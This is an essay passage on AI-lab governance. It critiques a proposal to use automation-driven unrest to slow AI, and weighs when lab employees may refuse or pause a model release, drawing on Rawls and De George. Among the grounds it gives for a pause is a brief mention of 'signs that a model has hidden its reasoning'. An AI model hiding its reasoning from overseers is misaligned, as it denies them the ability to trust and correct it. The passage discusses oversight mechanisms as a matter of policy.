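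Their defence is that automation is normally an acceptable way to harm workers, since nearly everyone benefits in the long run. That covers a firm that replaces staff to produce something more cheaply and gives them proper notice. It doesn't obviously cover an activist who opposes unemployment support so that people will become angry enough to be useful, because the activist is using people's suffering in a way the firm is not.

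The plan may also lead to a ban on deployment that leaves research untouched, since that would be enough to satisfy people who have lost their jobs to AI and want it kept out of their workplaces. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves argue that such a ban would be dangerous, because research would continue and companies might later release much stronger models all at once. They hope labour movements would keep up the pressure on research, and perhaps learn to distinguish work on safety from work on capabilities, but they give little reason to think that people who had just got their jobs back would do this.

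One objection they consider is that AI could become dangerous before it has replaced enough workers to cause a revolt. They reply that mass automation should come first, because investors will stop paying unless companies keep releasing profitable products. This is plausible but far from certain. Investors also pay for expected profits, and by November 2026 staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were already worried about models that no customer had used.

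Finally, the strategy needs some people to speed up automation while others organise those it harms. The paper acknowledges that the strategy might collapse if this became public. It would surely collapse if the unions found out.

Their argument is more convincing without the deliberate harm. Specialists can delay a model but can't pass a law. Displaced workers can vote for a law that halts a training run, though they can't halt one themselves. Automation may also reduce specialists' power while increasing the number of angry voters. A specialist who refuses to work bears much of the burden herself, which makes her a more respectable ally for those voters than someone who had hoped they would lose their jobs.

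### When is a refusal justified?

Rawls distinguished civil disobedience from conscientious refusal. In civil disobedience, people break the law openly and without violence to persuade the majority that a law or policy is unjust, and they accept the punishment. In conscientious refusal, a person disobeys a direct order because she can't in good conscience obey it, whether or not she expects to change anyone's mind. Rawls was writing about citizens of a nearly just democracy. His standards apply to companies only by analogy, since employees, unlike conscripts, can resign.

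One engineer asking to be left out of a project is closer to conscientious refusal, but fifty engineers announcing that they won't release a model until the company changes it is closer to civil disobedience, for which Rawls sets stricter conditions. The injustice should be substantial and clear and, except in extreme cases, ordinary appeals should already have failed. If many groups have equally good claims, they may have to limit their protests so that the combined effect doesn't damage institutions worth keeping.

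Rawls's requirement that the injustice be clear is the hardest for AI staff to meet. His examples of clear injustice include denying a minority the vote. He thought economic policy mostly unsuitable for civil disobedience, because informed people disagree about it and self-interest is hard to rule out. Predictions about what a new model will do are more like economic policy. A company that skips a test it publicly promised to run is a clearer case, because anyone can compare the promise with what the company did.

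If safety researchers are allowed to stop a release, employees who object to military customers, sexual content or layoffs will want the same power. Each group might have a reasonable case, but a company that stopped for all of them would release very little.

A deeper problem with the analogy is that withholding expertise works as a threat, because it costs the company money until the company gives in. Rawls says that civil disobedience may warn and admonish but "is not itself a threat". A group that relies on this pressure is closer to striking than to appealing to anyone's sense of justice, and it needs to show that the harm it expects to prevent outweighs the harm it causes.

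Philosophers disagree about whether private objectors deserve more protection than public ones. *Conscientious Objection and Civil Disobedience* (Brownlee, 2012) challenges the dominant liberal view that they do. Brownlee's position has some merit at an AI company, because a public refusal gives managers and outsiders reasons they can check, while a private one may leave everyone else exposed to the danger.

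The philosopher Richard De George wrote about a closer case, engineers who think their company's product is unsafe. Lee quotes his rule of thumb in *DeGeorge's Conditions*. Engineers may go public if the product will do serious and considerable harm, they have told their superiors, and they have then exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board. They have a duty to go public only if they also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

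De George was writing about disclosure, whereas refusal gives away no secrets, so it arguably needs less justification. If an engineer waits to refuse until the board has heard her, the company may already have released the model. It seems more reasonable to let her refuse while the board considers her complaint, as long as she tells the board promptly.

Under his last condition, an engineer whom the company can replace in a week has no duty to refuse, because she has little evidence that her refusal would prevent anything. If thirty colleagues would join her and the company can't manage without them, she may have that duty. People who organise a refusal could therefore all acquire a duty to do what each was previously only permitted to do.

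### What would a right to stop work need?

The developers' published measures described earlier, such as Anthropic's anonymous reporting channel, let staff object, but executives can still go ahead. The individual right to refuse that DeepMind staff have asked for would still let managers reassign the work. Under a right to stop work, like the one offshore drilling crews have, nobody would do the disputed work until someone had reviewed the objection.

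A developer could make a short pause easy to trigger and a long one difficult. Suppose any five of the 50 specialists could delay a release by three days. The table's figures imply that they would wrongly delay about one safe release in ten, whether or not their mistakes were independent. If a week's delay costs $50 million, three days cost about $21 million, an average of a little over $2 million per safe release. In return, the developer would almost always take a second look at a danger even if only one specialist in five was ready to act on it.

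Another reason to favour a short pause is that a company can end it at any time, but can't take back model weights once it has published them. The right to pause a deployment should probably not cover urgent security fixes, since delaying those could be dangerous.

The people able to stop a deployment should be those who know the model, including contractors and the engineers who run it. Their judgements would be a little more independent if they submitted their objections privately before discussing them. Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility of letting everyone affected vote, but the public can't judge secret test results. An outside reviewer is a more practical way to represent the public.

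A specific concern, such as a failed or missing test or signs that a model has hidden its reasoning, should be enough for a three-day pause. De George's standard of documented evidence that would convince an impartial observer would be too strict for this, because specialists may need the three days to collect that evidence. His standard would suit a decision to stop the release for months. General pessimism about AI shouldn't count in either case, since it would apply equally to every model and no review could resolve it.

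The reviewer must be someone other than the manager who wants to launch. *A Right to Warn* proposed an anonymous route to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Its signers agreed to use that route first once it existed, Computer Weekly reports. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 could be part of such a body. Some employees feared that giving them the same access as staff could endanger the security of the companies' most valuable technology, El Cronista reports. Evaluators who depend on the company for access might also hesitate to upset it.

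The reviewer would need options besides approving or blocking a release. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions that one option under consideration is to offer the strongest systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. That might satisfy staff who fear misuse by the public, but not those who think the model is unsafe even inside the company.

Any rule for ending the pause creates an incentive to stall. If the pause ends automatically after three days, managers can be slow to hand over documents. If it continues until the reviewer decides, a few employees can hold up a release by prolonging the argument. One solution would be to extend the pause only while the company still owes the reviewer information. If executives could overrule the reviewer, they should at least have to give the board and the regulator their reasons in writing.

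In the United States, staff would also need the right to refuse written into their contracts, because labour law generally doesn't protect people who refuse one task and carry on with the rest. A contract wouldn't help specialists who never see the evidence. OpenAI has been tightening limits on what employees can access, partly to stop dishonest ones from tampering with its systems. If only four of the 50 specialists can see a worrying result, they can't recruit a fifth without telling someone who isn't supposed to know.
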